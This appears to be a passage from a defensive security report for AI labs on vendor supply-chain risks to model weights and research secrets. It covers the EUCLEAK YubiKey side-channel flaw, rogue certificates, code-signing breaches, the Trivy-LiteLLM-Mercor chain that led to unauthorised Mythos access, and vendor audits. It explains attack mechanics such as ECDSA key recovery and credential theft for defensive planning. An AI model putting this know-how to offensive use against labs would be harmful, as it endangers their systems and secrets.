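FIDO keys normally sign with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the device picks a new random number *k*, calculates a number *r* from it, and then calculates

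*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* · *d*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message and *n* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s* · *k* − *h*) mod *n*

Infineon, a German manufacturer, supplied both the YubiKey's chip and the cryptographic library that did this arithmetic. The time the library took to calculate *k*⁻¹ varied with the numbers involved, and the variation showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Roche studied the effect on an older programmable smart card with a similar chip, then extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of security certification.

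Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists the affected products:

- YubiKey 5 and Security Key devices with firmware (the device's built-in software) older than version 5.7
- YubiKey Bio devices older than 5.7.2
- YubiHSM 2 devices older than 2.4.0, which companies use to store keys for servers and code signing

An attacker needs the YubiKey itself and specialised equipment, and must know which accounts to target. Some accounts also require a password or PIN. NinjaLab says that a few minutes of measurements are enough, so an attacker could take a key, copy it and return it. The owner might not notice, because the original would still work.

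In *Security Advisory SB-2024-01*, Swissbit judges that probably only nation-states or attackers with similar resources could exploit the same flaw in another brand of key. But Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that a team at NCC Group, a security consultancy, reproduced the attack in two weeks with partly homemade equipment. The team had Roche's published method to follow, as an attacker would. Two weeks of specialists' time is well within the budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate, so obtaining the right person's key may now be harder than carrying out the attack.

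Yubico learned of the flaw in April 2024 and began shipping keys with its own cryptographic library on 21 May, more than three months before it published the advisory. Owners of older keys could not install the new version because YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so the only complete remedy for a firmware flaw is a new key. Yubico argues that updates could introduce new weaknesses. The policy also prevents an intruder at Yubico from altering a key that a researcher already has, a protection that most endpoint agents lack.

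Yubico rated the problem as moderate, 4.9 out of 10 for severity, and did not offer a replacement programme. It advised customers to keep their keys with them and to cancel lost ones promptly. That is reasonable advice for most people, and NinjaLab agrees that using an affected key is still safer than using none. Swissbit could not patch keys already sold either, but it told likely targets of state attackers to stop using the affected models for passwordless logins.

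An AI lab should follow Swissbit's stricter advice for any affected key that gives access to the research cluster or the identity provider's administration console. It can replace those keys first and ordinary staff's keys later. Until the new keys arrive, the lab can require a PIN for each login and configure accounts so that the key won't sign without it. A thief who stole a YubiKey set up this way would also need its PIN.

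Infineon's library had already had a different flaw in 2017. It generated some RSA encryption keys so weak that attackers could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the device. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* reports that the flaw affected security chips in millions of computers and several makers of smart cards and login devices. This earlier flaw did not affect the FIDO functions of YubiKeys.

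### Buying and registering hardware keys

A tampered hardware key could contain a private key that the attacker already knows. No such attack on an AI lab is publicly known, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe US intelligence officers opening parcels of network equipment in transit and planting surveillance devices. A lab can make interception harder by ordering from the manufacturer or an authorised reseller, avoiding orders addressed to named researchers, and handing out keys from its stock at random. It should record serial numbers on arrival and keep the stock locked up. Tamper-evident packaging helps a little, although a skilled attacker may be able to copy it.

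FIDO keys also support attestation. When someone registers a key, it can sign a statement of its make and model with an attestation key that the manufacturer installed. The identity provider can then reject models the lab hasn't approved, as well as passkeys that synchronise through a cloud account.

Attestation depends on a key that the manufacturer must keep secret, and many devices of the same model usually share that key to protect users' privacy. Yubico warns that an attacker could use EUCLEAK to extract the attestation key from an affected YubiKey and build a fake that passes the check. A lab can respond by removing affected versions from its approved list. Even if the key has not been compromised, attestation proves only that a device holds it, so a genuine device that an attacker has modified might still pass.

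Registration needs as much care as delivery, because an impostor who registers their own genuine YubiKey to a researcher's account can log in without defeating the key's security. A lab can register keys for its most sensitive accounts in person, with someone who knows the employee, and cancel the old key at the same meeting. A mass replacement is a good time for an attacker to phone the help desk, because a fraudulent request to register a new key is harder to notice among many real ones.

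### A second brand of key

Some companies buy two brands of hardware key so that a flaw in one doesn't affect every employee. EUCLEAK shows why brand is a poor guide to whether two products share a flaw.

| Product | Cryptographic library | Affected by EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| YubiKey 5 before version 5.7 | Infineon's | Yes |
| YubiKey 5 from version 5.7 | Yubico's | No known effect |
| Swissbit iShield Key 1 before version 3.35.0 | Infineon's | Yes |
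| Feitian keys sold in 2024 with an Infineon chip | Feitian's | No known effect |

In early 2024, a lab using both YubiKeys and Swissbit keys would have had the same flaw in both brands. YubiKeys and Feitian keys might have shared a chip supplier but not the flaw, though a fault in the chip itself could still have affected both. The lab should therefore ask each manufacturer who made the chip and who wrote the cryptographic library, and record those companies as fourth parties.

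If each researcher registers hardware keys from two brands and can log in with either, the lab can disable one brand overnight without locking anyone out. But an attacker then needs only a flaw in the weaker brand. For two brands to protect secrets better than one, the lab has to require both for the same action, for example by giving different brands to the two people who must approve a copy of the model weights.

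### What a rogue certificate allows

A certificate authority (CA) vouches for a website's public key by signing a certificate. A rogue certificate is one that a CA signed without the site owner's permission. An attacker who holds the matching private key can run a server that passes as the real one.

The attacker still has to get users to connect to that server, for example by controlling a hotel's Wi-Fi, an internet provider or the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into a network address. The certificate doesn't contain the real site's private key, and it doesn't let the attacker log in to the site, run code on its servers or, with modern encryption, read traffic recorded earlier.

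An attacker with a rogue certificate and control of the network can defeat a hardware key's protection against fake login pages, because the fake page has the right address. When a researcher touches her key, the attacker passes its response to the real site and keeps the session token that the site sends back.

The lab's own gateway should stop the attacker from using that token on the research cluster, since the attacker's computer has no certificate from the lab. The attacker can't use the researcher's certificate by relaying messages either. Her laptop signs a record of the connection, including the certificate the other side presented, so the signature doesn't match the attacker's own connection to the gateway. Hosted chat and document services outside the gateway would remain exposed.

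### DigiNotar

In summer 2011, an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, identified 531 rogue certificates in the names of Google, Microsoft and several intelligence agencies, among others. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in protected hardware, but this was little help because the intruder controlled the servers that sent certificates to the hardware for signing.

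The intruder obtained a certificate covering all Google's addresses on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it found, but missed that one and told neither browser makers nor the public. In late August a user in Iran reported that Chrome was warning him about Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs that Google used, so it rejected the DigiNotar certificate for Google's sites, which most other browsers accepted.

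Fox-IT counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had encountered the rogue Google certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. Several people can share an address, and one person can use several, so the number of people affected may be different. Whoever intercepted the traffic could have read the users' email or taken their session tokens.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had to replace certificates across its own services and took over DigiNotar's operations in the meantime.

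### Limiting who can issue certificates

Google protected its users by building a list into its own browser, which few other companies can do. Most sites now rely on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record newly issued certificates. Chrome and Apple's Safari have required log entries for new public certificates since 2018, and Firefox has done so on desktop computers since 2025. A secret certificate like the one for Google would now trigger a warning in all three.

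Certificate Transparency logs don't prevent a certificate authority from issuing a rogue certificate, so a lab has to monitor them for its domain names and investigate any certificate it didn't order. If the lab's login page is on the identity provider's domain, only the provider can tell which certificates for that domain are genuine. Many non-browser programs, including tools that engineers use to download code, don't check whether a certificate has been logged.

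Attackers can read the logs too. Logging an internal server's certificate makes the server's name public, which may reveal a project or the software the lab runs. The people who reached Claude Mythos through a contractor's access had guessed its location from naming patterns, so a lab has reason to keep such names out of public records.

The lab can also publish a DNS entry, called a CAA record, that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for its sites. CAs have had to check these records since 2017. The record can limit issuance to the lab's own account at one CA, which helps if someone tries to order a certificate through another customer's account. A CAA record would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who could have skipped the check.

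CAA records also depend on whoever runs the lab's DNS. Before issuing a certificate, a CA usually asks the applicant to prove control of the domain by placing a code on the website or in its DNS. Someone who controls the DNS can change the CAA record, place the code and receive a certificate from a CA that has followed every rule. The vendor inventory should therefore list the DNS host and the company that registered the lab's domain name alongside the CA.

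Internal systems don't need public certificates. Tern can run a private CA for its research cluster and remove all public CAs from the list the cluster's machines accept. A break-in at a company like DigiNotar would then not affect connections inside the cluster, and the server names would stay out of the public logs. The private CA's main key would be a new secret to protect, so Tern should keep it offline in hardware and require two people to use it. If Tern rents the private CA from a cloud company, that company may be able to issue certificates that the cluster accepts.

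Laptops are harder, because they need public CAs to browse the web. If Tern adds its private CA to their list of trusted CAs without restrictions, anyone who stole that CA's key could impersonate any website to Tern's staff. Chrome doesn't require certificates from privately added CAs to appear in public logs, so the theft could go unnoticed. Tern can reduce the risk by restricting the CA to Tern's own addresses. Security products that inspect encrypted web traffic often add an unrestricted CA to every laptop, and the lab should find out whether the vendor holds its key.

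### Shorter certificate lifetimes

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of public website certificates in three steps. The rules also limit how long a CA can reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the site's domain name.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the check on the name |
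|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

A shorter certificate lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen private key or rogue certificate. A certificate authority can also revoke a certificate early, but browsers don't always detect the revocation. But DigiNotar's intruder needed only a few weeks, so even a 47-day limit would have left time for much of that attack.

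The change makes renewal by hand impractical. Suppose Tern has 500 public certificates and renews each one when a third of its lifetime remains. It would handle about 700 renewals a year with 398-day certificates and about 5,800 with 47-day certificates, which only software can do reliably.

Automation makes the lab more dependent on its issuer from day to day. If the CA or the renewal software stops working, Tern will have about 16 days before its first 47-day certificates expire, compared with 133 days under the old limit. The renewal software also needs access to replace certificates on servers, and it often holds a password that lets it change the lab's DNS, which is enough to obtain more certificates. A lab can limit that password to changing the DNS entries used for renewal.

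### When browsers stop trusting a CA

On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new website certificates from Entrust, a large North American CA. Google objected that Entrust had failed for years to follow the industry's rules and had not made the improvements it promised. Nobody had broken into Entrust. Google later extended the cut-off slightly, to 11 November, and Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, set similar dates.

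Certificates issued before the cut-off worked until they expired, so Entrust's customers had more than four months to find another supplier, and some could wait longer by renewing just before the cut-off. Entrust arranged to sell certificates issued by another CA, SSL.com, and later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

Customers can get far less notice. In July 2024 DigiCert, another large CA, found an error in how it had checked that applicants controlled their sites. Industry rules required it to revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours, although some customers obtained a few extra days. A revocation like this could prevent a lab's staff from reaching the login page and its users from reaching the product, but it wouldn't expose the lab's secrets.

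A second CA is useful if the lab has already opened an account with it, named it in its CAA record and practised switching to it. Each CA the lab names is another company that can issue certificates for its sites, so two is probably enough. The private CA for the research cluster also needs a backup and a reminder before its certificates expire, because browser makers won't give the lab four months' warning of a problem there.

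### Keeping code-signing keys away from build machines

A stolen code-signing key can be more dangerous than a stolen website key, because a program signed with it may run on thousands of computers without the thief having to intercept any traffic. Intruders used a stolen certificate from Bit9, a security company, to sign malware that its customers' computers accepted. The theft became public in 2013.

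The lab can keep the private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data on request and is designed never to reveal the key. Since June 2023, industry rules have required this kind of protection for code-signing certificates from public CAs. Apple issues the certificates for Mac applications itself, so those rules don't cover them. HSMs can have flaws too. The EUCLEAK vulnerability affected the YubiHSM 2, among other products. Yubico advised YubiHSM 2 owners to sign with RSA or Ed25519 keys, because the flaw affected only ECDSA keys.

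A hardware security module (HSM) prevents a signing key from being copied, but it will still sign malicious code if the request appears to come from an authorised machine. DigiNotar had this problem. It is a particular danger for build machines, which turn source code into finished programs, because they download and run code written by strangers. They are therefore a poor place to keep either the key or unlimited permission to use it.

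Signing is safer in a separate service that never runs the program it signs. When Tern releases a new image for its weight servers, the build machine sends the signing service the image's digest, a short number that changes if the image does. The service confirms that the source code passed review and that a second, independent build machine produced the same digest. Then two people approve the release, and the HSM signs it. The service records each signature where the build machine can't alter it, so Tern can later compare what it signed with what it meant to release.

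This procedure takes time, and getting two machines to produce identical results can require a lot of engineering. Tern might use the full procedure for weight servers and identity systems, and only one automatic check for ordinary internal tools.

### OpenAI's certificate replacements in 2026

OpenAI had to replace code-signing certificates twice in 2026 after attackers put malicious code in software that its developers used. Both attacks involved npm, a public service where programmers download JavaScript packages.

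The first began with Axios, a popular software package that helps programs communicate over the internet. Attackers took over its maintainer's npm account and published two versions containing a backdoor. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026).

On 31 March, an automated process that OpenAI used in signing its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and Codex, downloaded and ran one of these versions. The process had access to the signing certificate and the material needed for notarization, in which Apple checks a program and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks programs without this approval.

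OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) concludes that the malicious code probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of when the certificate entered the process. OpenAI replaced it anyway, reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate, and found nothing unexpected. It also reported no evidence of access to user data or changes to its software.

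OpenAI blamed two configuration mistakes. The process referred to a component by a movable label, which can later point to a different version, rather than by a code that identifies its exact contents. It also set no minimum age for new packages. CPO Magazine reports that the malicious versions were available for three hours, so a rule to wait even one day would have kept them out. Like a delay on endpoint updates, the rule would not help against a backdoor that nobody noticed for months.

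OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate until 8 May, because immediate revocation would have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of existing applications. It could wait because it had stopped new notarizations with the old certificate. Malware signed with a stolen key would therefore have lacked Apple's approval, and macOS would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning. However, OpenAI had weakened the separation between signing and notarization by giving one automated process both the certificate and the notarization material.

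The second attack came through TanStack, another set of npm packages, as part of a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. It affected two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited number of internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took some credentials from them. Those repositories also contained signing certificates. OpenAI says its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were "impacted" but does not say whether the intruders copied any.

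OpenAI replaced the certificates and re-signed all its applications. Mac users had to update by 12 June, when OpenAI was due to revoke the old certificate, while Windows and iOS users didn't have to do anything. OpenAI again found no misuse of the certificates and no sign that customer data or its intellectual property had been affected. These are OpenAI's own findings, although it hired an outside forensics firm both times.

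After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun phasing in a minimum age for packages and better protection for signing credentials, but the two employees' computers had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. A lab in the same position could start with the computers of people who can open repositories containing signing keys, or move the keys out of the repositories first.

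Neither notice describes access to model weights, and a key for signing consumer applications doesn't give access to the system that stores them. The key could still help an attacker get closer to the weights, because a lab's employees use its applications too. A fake version of Codex with OpenAI's genuine signature would look trustworthy on an engineer's laptop, and the engineer might give it access to the company's code. To prevent this, the lab can set its managed computers to install its own applications only from an internal source, and to check each one against the signing service's records as well as its signature.

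## Ranking vendor breaches by how near they bring an attacker to the weights

A lab can compare its vendors by writing down what an attacker would still have to do to reach the weights after breaching each one. For example, a stolen key for signing employees' logins leaves an attacker much less to do than a stolen key for signing a consumer app, though both are serious. At most labs, breaches of the workforce identity provider, the endpoint vendor, and the tools that build and sign software are probably the most likely to open a path to the weights. An attacker who breaches any other vendor usually needs more luck, more time or help from an insider.

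### Writing a path as a chain of conditions

A theft of weights that starts at a vendor has four conditions:

1. An attacker breaches the vendor.
2. The breach gives the attacker something usable at the lab, such as a login, a password or a way to run commands.
3. That access reaches a system that can read the weights.
4. The weights leave the lab before anyone notices and stops the transfer.

Past breaches failed at different conditions on this list. The agent that got into WorkOS's internal tool met the first condition but not the second because, according to WorkOS, it never reached the login service. The intruder who stole session tokens from Okta's support system met the second condition at Cloudflare, but separate controls protected Cloudflare's production network, so an equivalent attack on a lab would have failed at the third.

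The lab can then estimate a probability for each condition and multiply them:

P(theft) = P(breach) × P(access | breach) × P(reach | access) × P(exit | reach)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each estimate assumes the attacker has already met all the earlier conditions. This matters because an attacker skilled enough to break into an identity provider is also more likely than most to get past the lab's alarms.

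Suppose Tern, the invented lab, estimates that its workforce identity provider has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. It assumes a 30% chance that the breach would give the attacker usable access to Tern, a 20% chance that this access would reach a system that can read the weights, and a 10% chance that the weights would then leave unnoticed. These inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them at a real lab. They give

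0.05 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0003, or 0.03% a year.

The third figure is low because Tern keeps the list of people who can read weights in a separate system. If the research cluster took that list from the identity provider instead, Tern might raise the third figure to 90%. The result would then be 0.135% a year, four and a half times as high, even though the provider's security had not changed.

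The fourth figure might rise too. If the staff who watch for large transfers log in to their monitoring tools through the same provider, the attacker may be able to turn off the alarm. Raising the fourth figure from 10% to 50% brings the result to 0.675%.

### Which input changes the ranking

The next table adds two other vendors, again with invented figures.

| Tern's vendor | Breach in a year | Usable access | Reaches the weights | Leaves unnoticed | Result per year |
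|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, separate weight access | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.03% |
| Identity provider, shared weight access | 5% | 30% | 90% | 10% | 0.135% |
| Endpoint vendor | 3% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.06% |
| Sales-database vendor | 30% | 40% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0012% |

When access to the weights is separate, the endpoint vendor is a greater danger than the identity provider. The identity provider becomes the greater danger once the chance of reaching the weights passes 40%. The sales-database vendor remains last, even though Tern expects it to be breached six times as often as the identity provider.

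The third input deserves the most attention because it varies most between vendors and depends on how the lab has built its own systems. The lab can also test it. Tern could give a trusted test team an administrator's account at the identity provider and see whether the team can reach a program that reads weights. Tern has no similar way to test how often attackers will breach the provider.

The fourth input often doesn't change the ranking. If every path ends at the same storage system, an egress limit that cuts this input from 10% to 1% makes every result ten times smaller. The limit is still worth having because it helps against breaches of vendors the lab forgot to list. A path that ends at a less protected copy, such as an old backup, needs its own figure.

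The results are too uncertain to serve as predictions. If each of the four inputs for the identity provider could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.0004% to 2.4%, rather than 0.03%. There are no public thefts of this kind to check the estimates against, and RAND's scores can't replace that check because they don't cover how often attackers will try an operation against a lab. Attackers can also switch routes, so if Tern closes the path through its identity provider, a determined group may put more effort into the endpoint vendor, and the figures in that row will then be too low.

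These problems affect a comparison less because some errors apply equally to every row. If Tern is too optimistic about its egress limit, that error applies to all its vendors and doesn't change their order. The order is unreliable when two results are close. Tern shouldn't use these numbers to choose between the identity provider at 0.03% and the endpoint vendor at 0.06%, but it can use them to prioritize both over the sales database.

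### The ranking

The table below ranks seven types of vendor for a lab whose staff log in to the research cluster through single sign-on and whose laptops and administration machines run a vendor's endpoint agent. In every case, the attacker must also get the weights out unnoticed.

| Rank | Vendor type | What a breach can provide | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workforce identity provider | Logins as any employee | A cluster that accepts the login without an independent check |
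| 2 | Endpoint management | Control of staff computers, and perhaps of servers | An agent on a weight server, or on the computer of someone who is logged in to one |
| 3 | Code signing and build tools | Malicious code in trusted software, or passwords that automated jobs use | An update that reaches the weight servers, or a job with permission to read weights |
| 4 | Hardware keys | Logins as the owner of one key | Physical access to the key, often its PIN, and an owner with access to weights |
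| 5 | Public certificate authorities | A convincing copy of a login page | Control of the victim's network traffic, and a session that the cluster accepts |
| 6 | Customer identity | Accounts on the lab's products | An employee's account with links to internal systems, then a route from those systems to the weights |
| 7 | Sales and support systems | Details that make a deception convincing | An employee who is deceived, then a route from that employee's access to the weights |

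The identity provider ranks first because one breach can expose every employee's account and often the other security products too. If Tern's administrators open the endpoint vendor's console through single sign-on, an attacker who can forge their logins can also do anything the endpoint agent can. Endpoint management could reasonably rank first, because the agent runs on the computer after login and can use a session that the hardware key and the lab's gateway have already approved. It also runs on the laptops of the people who administer the identity provider. The right order for a particular lab probably depends on how staff log in to the endpoint console and which machines run the agent.

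Build tools, in third place, are the hardest to rank. Automated jobs often have their own passwords, so an attacker who steals one may not need to impersonate an employee. Someone who investigates cloud break-ins might rank build tools first for that reason. But a job that only tests or packages software doesn't need to read weights, and a lab can remove that permission without slowing anyone down. Jobs that load new models onto inference servers are the difficult cases because they can't work without that permission.

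In May 2026, attackers in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which also reached two OpenAI employees' computers, released a malicious version of the AI developer Mistral's Python package, mistralai, according to a LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026). Programmers use the package to connect their applications to Mistral's models. It is far from the weights, and a malicious copy mainly endangers the people who install it.

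Hardware keys rank fourth because the known attack on YubiKeys works on one key at a time and requires the attacker to hold it. Login devices that display codes belong higher if their maker keeps the seeds, since stealing them could affect every user. Public CAs rank below hardware keys mainly because the attacker must also control the network. A government that controls an internet provider can easily do this, so a lab whose staff travel to countries with such governments might reverse the two rankings.

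Customer identity ranks sixth on the assumption that employees' product accounts can't start jobs on the research cluster. If a lab's staff use a coding agent to run experiments there, the vendor that handles product logins may belong beside the workforce identity provider in the ranking.

Sales and support systems that hold only records rank last. A support system that holds administrators' session tokens, as Okta's did, should rank as high as the identity provider.

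### From Trivy to Mythos

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 followed breaches at the data supplier Mercor and at LiteLLM, whose free code library connects applications to AI services. This is the longest publicly reported chain of vendor breaches ending at a frontier lab's model, so it is a useful test of the ranking method.

Accounts conflict on where the chain began. Tom's Hardware relays an allegation that fake security credentials from a company called Delve caused the LiteLLM breach. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), instead trace the breach to Trivy in *Security Townhall Updates*. Trivy is a free program made by Aqua Security that scans software for weaknesses. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), of the security company JFrog, reached the same conclusion in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Trivy is the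 better-supported answer, because fake credentials might explain why people trusted LiteLLM but not how attackers published software in its name. LiteLLM says only that it believes Trivy was the source, and it hired Google's Mandiant team to confirm the source.

Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers took over Trivy. In late February they used a configuration mistake in its automated build system to steal a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool, so build systems already using those labels ran the attackers' code. That code stole passwords and keys before running the genuine scan, which finished normally.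 The Trivy team removed the malicious versions that evening, but the attackers got back in and published two more on 22 March.

LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own software. Dholakia and Jaff describe three weaknesses that let a bad scanner become a bad release:

- LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without fixing the version, so it accepted whatever the attackers had published.
- The scan shared an environment with every other step of the build, including the release of finished software.
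- The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored in that environment and did not expire.

Fixing any one of these would probably have broken the attack chain. A scanner needs to read the code but not the password used to publish it.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. Training clusters often use the same kinds of keys and tokens, so a lab that installed one of these versions on a machine with access to weights could have met the second and third conditions within minutes. Users of LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it fixed the version of each component in advance. Aqua's paid product also seems to have been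 unaffected, since Aqua builds it on separate systems and reviews changes from the free version before adding them.

The evidence for the next step is weaker. Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. The hacking group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relays a report that the intruders got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service for private network connections. The malicious LiteLLM code could have collected that credential, but no public account confirms that it did. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but that researchers suspected the group was working with TeamPCP, which has been linked to the LiteLLM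 attack.

Different people took the last step. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, members of a private Discord chat group began using it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they combined information leaked from Mercor with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), the group gave screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, which broke the story. The group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

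Anthropic could still cut off the group's access to the model, which would not be possible if the group had the weights. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, but they have to pay for the training and still don't have the original weights. The published reports don't suggest that the group reached a system that could read the weights, so the chain stopped before the third condition.

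This outcome fits the ranking, which would place a data supplier like Mercor well below an identity provider, though one case can't show that the ranking is right. The case also exposes a flaw in the calculation, because the four conditions describe a single attacker moving towards the weights. Here TeamPCP, Lapsus$ and the Discord group each seem to have had their own aims, and the Discord group needed only what the others had left behind. Tern should therefore count leaked information as partial access, especially if someone with a legitimate account could combine it with permissions they already have. It should also assume that attackers will learn the names and addresses of its models, and check each user's permission for each model separately.

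### Research secrets are closer to the surface

Stealing a research insight takes fewer steps than stealing the weights. An attacker who logs in as a Tern researcher may find descriptions of new training methods in the chat service and document store without accessing the cluster. The attacker can also copy them out more easily, because a ten-page document is far smaller than the weights and looks like normal office traffic.

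Suppose Tern keeps the first two figures for its identity provider at 5% and 30%, but estimates a 90% chance that the access reaches valuable research documents and an 80% chance that the documents leave unnoticed. These figures are invented too. The result is about 1.1% a year, 36 times the estimate for weights with separate access. Most measures that protect weights, such as approval by a second person and egress limits, do little to reduce this risk.

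Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why a lab can't easily protect insights the way it protects weights. RAND's second security level already requires a lab to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many routes of attack. A lab can't confine insights to servers, and some of the most valuable are very short. The experts the study consulted thought that someone could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an overheard phone call.

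The same experts judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed credentials, configuration mistakes and employees who are easily tricked. They assessed whether such attacks are feasible, not how often they succeed. Their judgements still suggest that securing ordinary office accounts is more urgent for protecting research secrets than for protecting weights, since a stolen password may be all an attacker needs to get the secrets. A criminal group without the resources to use a stolen insight could still sell it to a company or government that has them.

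A lab should therefore rank its vendors a second time, for research secrets. The identity provider stays at the top, but the companies that host chat, documents and meeting notes move up sharply, because they store the secrets and an intruder there may not need a login at the lab. Data suppliers move up too, because their instructions to workers can reveal how a lab selects and prepares training data. The study counts such methods as insights, although it excludes the raw data. Nolan notes unconfirmed reports that the Mercor breach exposed details of customers' secret AI projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

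The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into areas and giving each person access only to those they need. The experts largely agreed on this principle but disagreed about how much productivity to give up for it, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

Compartments also depend on vendors. At the study's third security level for insights, the lab's identity and access system enforces the boundaries between compartments. If that system belongs to an outside provider, an attacker who controls the provider may be able to enter every compartment. The fourth level adds separate encryption for each compartment, but that would help against a breached provider only if logging in through the same provider isn't enough to get the decryption keys.

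## Vetting vendors and setting contract terms

Once a lab has ranked its vendors, it can decide what each must prove before receiving access, and it should decide this separately for each power. Tern might let an endpoint vendor collect activity records after an ordinary review, but refuse to let it run commands on the machines that administer the cluster. If Tern approved whole companies instead, a vendor with one well-run product could gain a dangerous power through another product.

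### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Purchasing departments usually first ask vendors for an audit report. The most common kind in the United States is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add other subjects such as availability and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

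ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls to reduce them and reviews the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and a company can leave out any that it justifies as unnecessary. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. The certificate shows that the company manages security methodically but gives little detail about any one system.

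A vendor can pass both audits and still be breached, partly because the vendor chooses which systems the audits cover and may leave out an old internal tool like the one at WorkOS. Auditors also work from samples. Checking that a manager approved each of 25 new accounts, for example, would probably not reveal that an Okta employee had saved a service account's password to a personal Google profile. Above all, auditors mainly check whether the vendor follows its own rules, which may not have been designed to stop a spy agency.

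A SOC 2 report is worth reading beyond the auditor's opinion. It describes the systems covered, lists the tests that failed and sets out what customers must do themselves, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. It also shows whether the audit left out the vendor's own suppliers, as many audits do. The lab should confirm with the audit firm that the report is genuine.

### Evidence about a particular power

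Other kinds of evidence come closer to what an attacker would do.

| Evidence | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the chosen controls worked over a period | Systems outside the scope, and attacks the controls were not designed for |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the vendor manages security systematically | How well it protects a particular system |
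| Architecture review | What an attacker could do from each part of the vendor's system | Mistakes in building or configuring the system |
| Independent testing | Whether skilled testers can break in | Flaws outside the agreed time and scope, and later changes |
| Build provenance | Which source code and build process produced a program | Malicious code in the source |
| NIST's supply-chain guidance | Whether the lab has a sound process for managing suppliers | The actual security of any one vendor |

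In an architecture review, the vendor's engineers show the lab how the product works, and the lab asks what an intruder could do after breaking into each part. This is the best way to find a design in which one secret opens every customer's account, as at ConnectWise. An auditor might have confirmed that ConnectWise stored the secret correctly without questioning how much access it gave.

Independent testing can show whether the real system matches the diagram. The lab should ask for the full report and find out who set the scope, because a test of the login service doesn't cover the support desk. A clean result is limited evidence even when the testers are good. The flaw in Infineon's security chips went undetected through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of certification.

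Build provenance is a record of how a program was made. The usual standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which has three build levels. At Level 1, the publisher supplies a record that names the source code and the build process. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate each build from the others and keep the signing key away from the build steps that the program's developers control. A customer's computers can then reject any program whose record is missing or names the wrong source.

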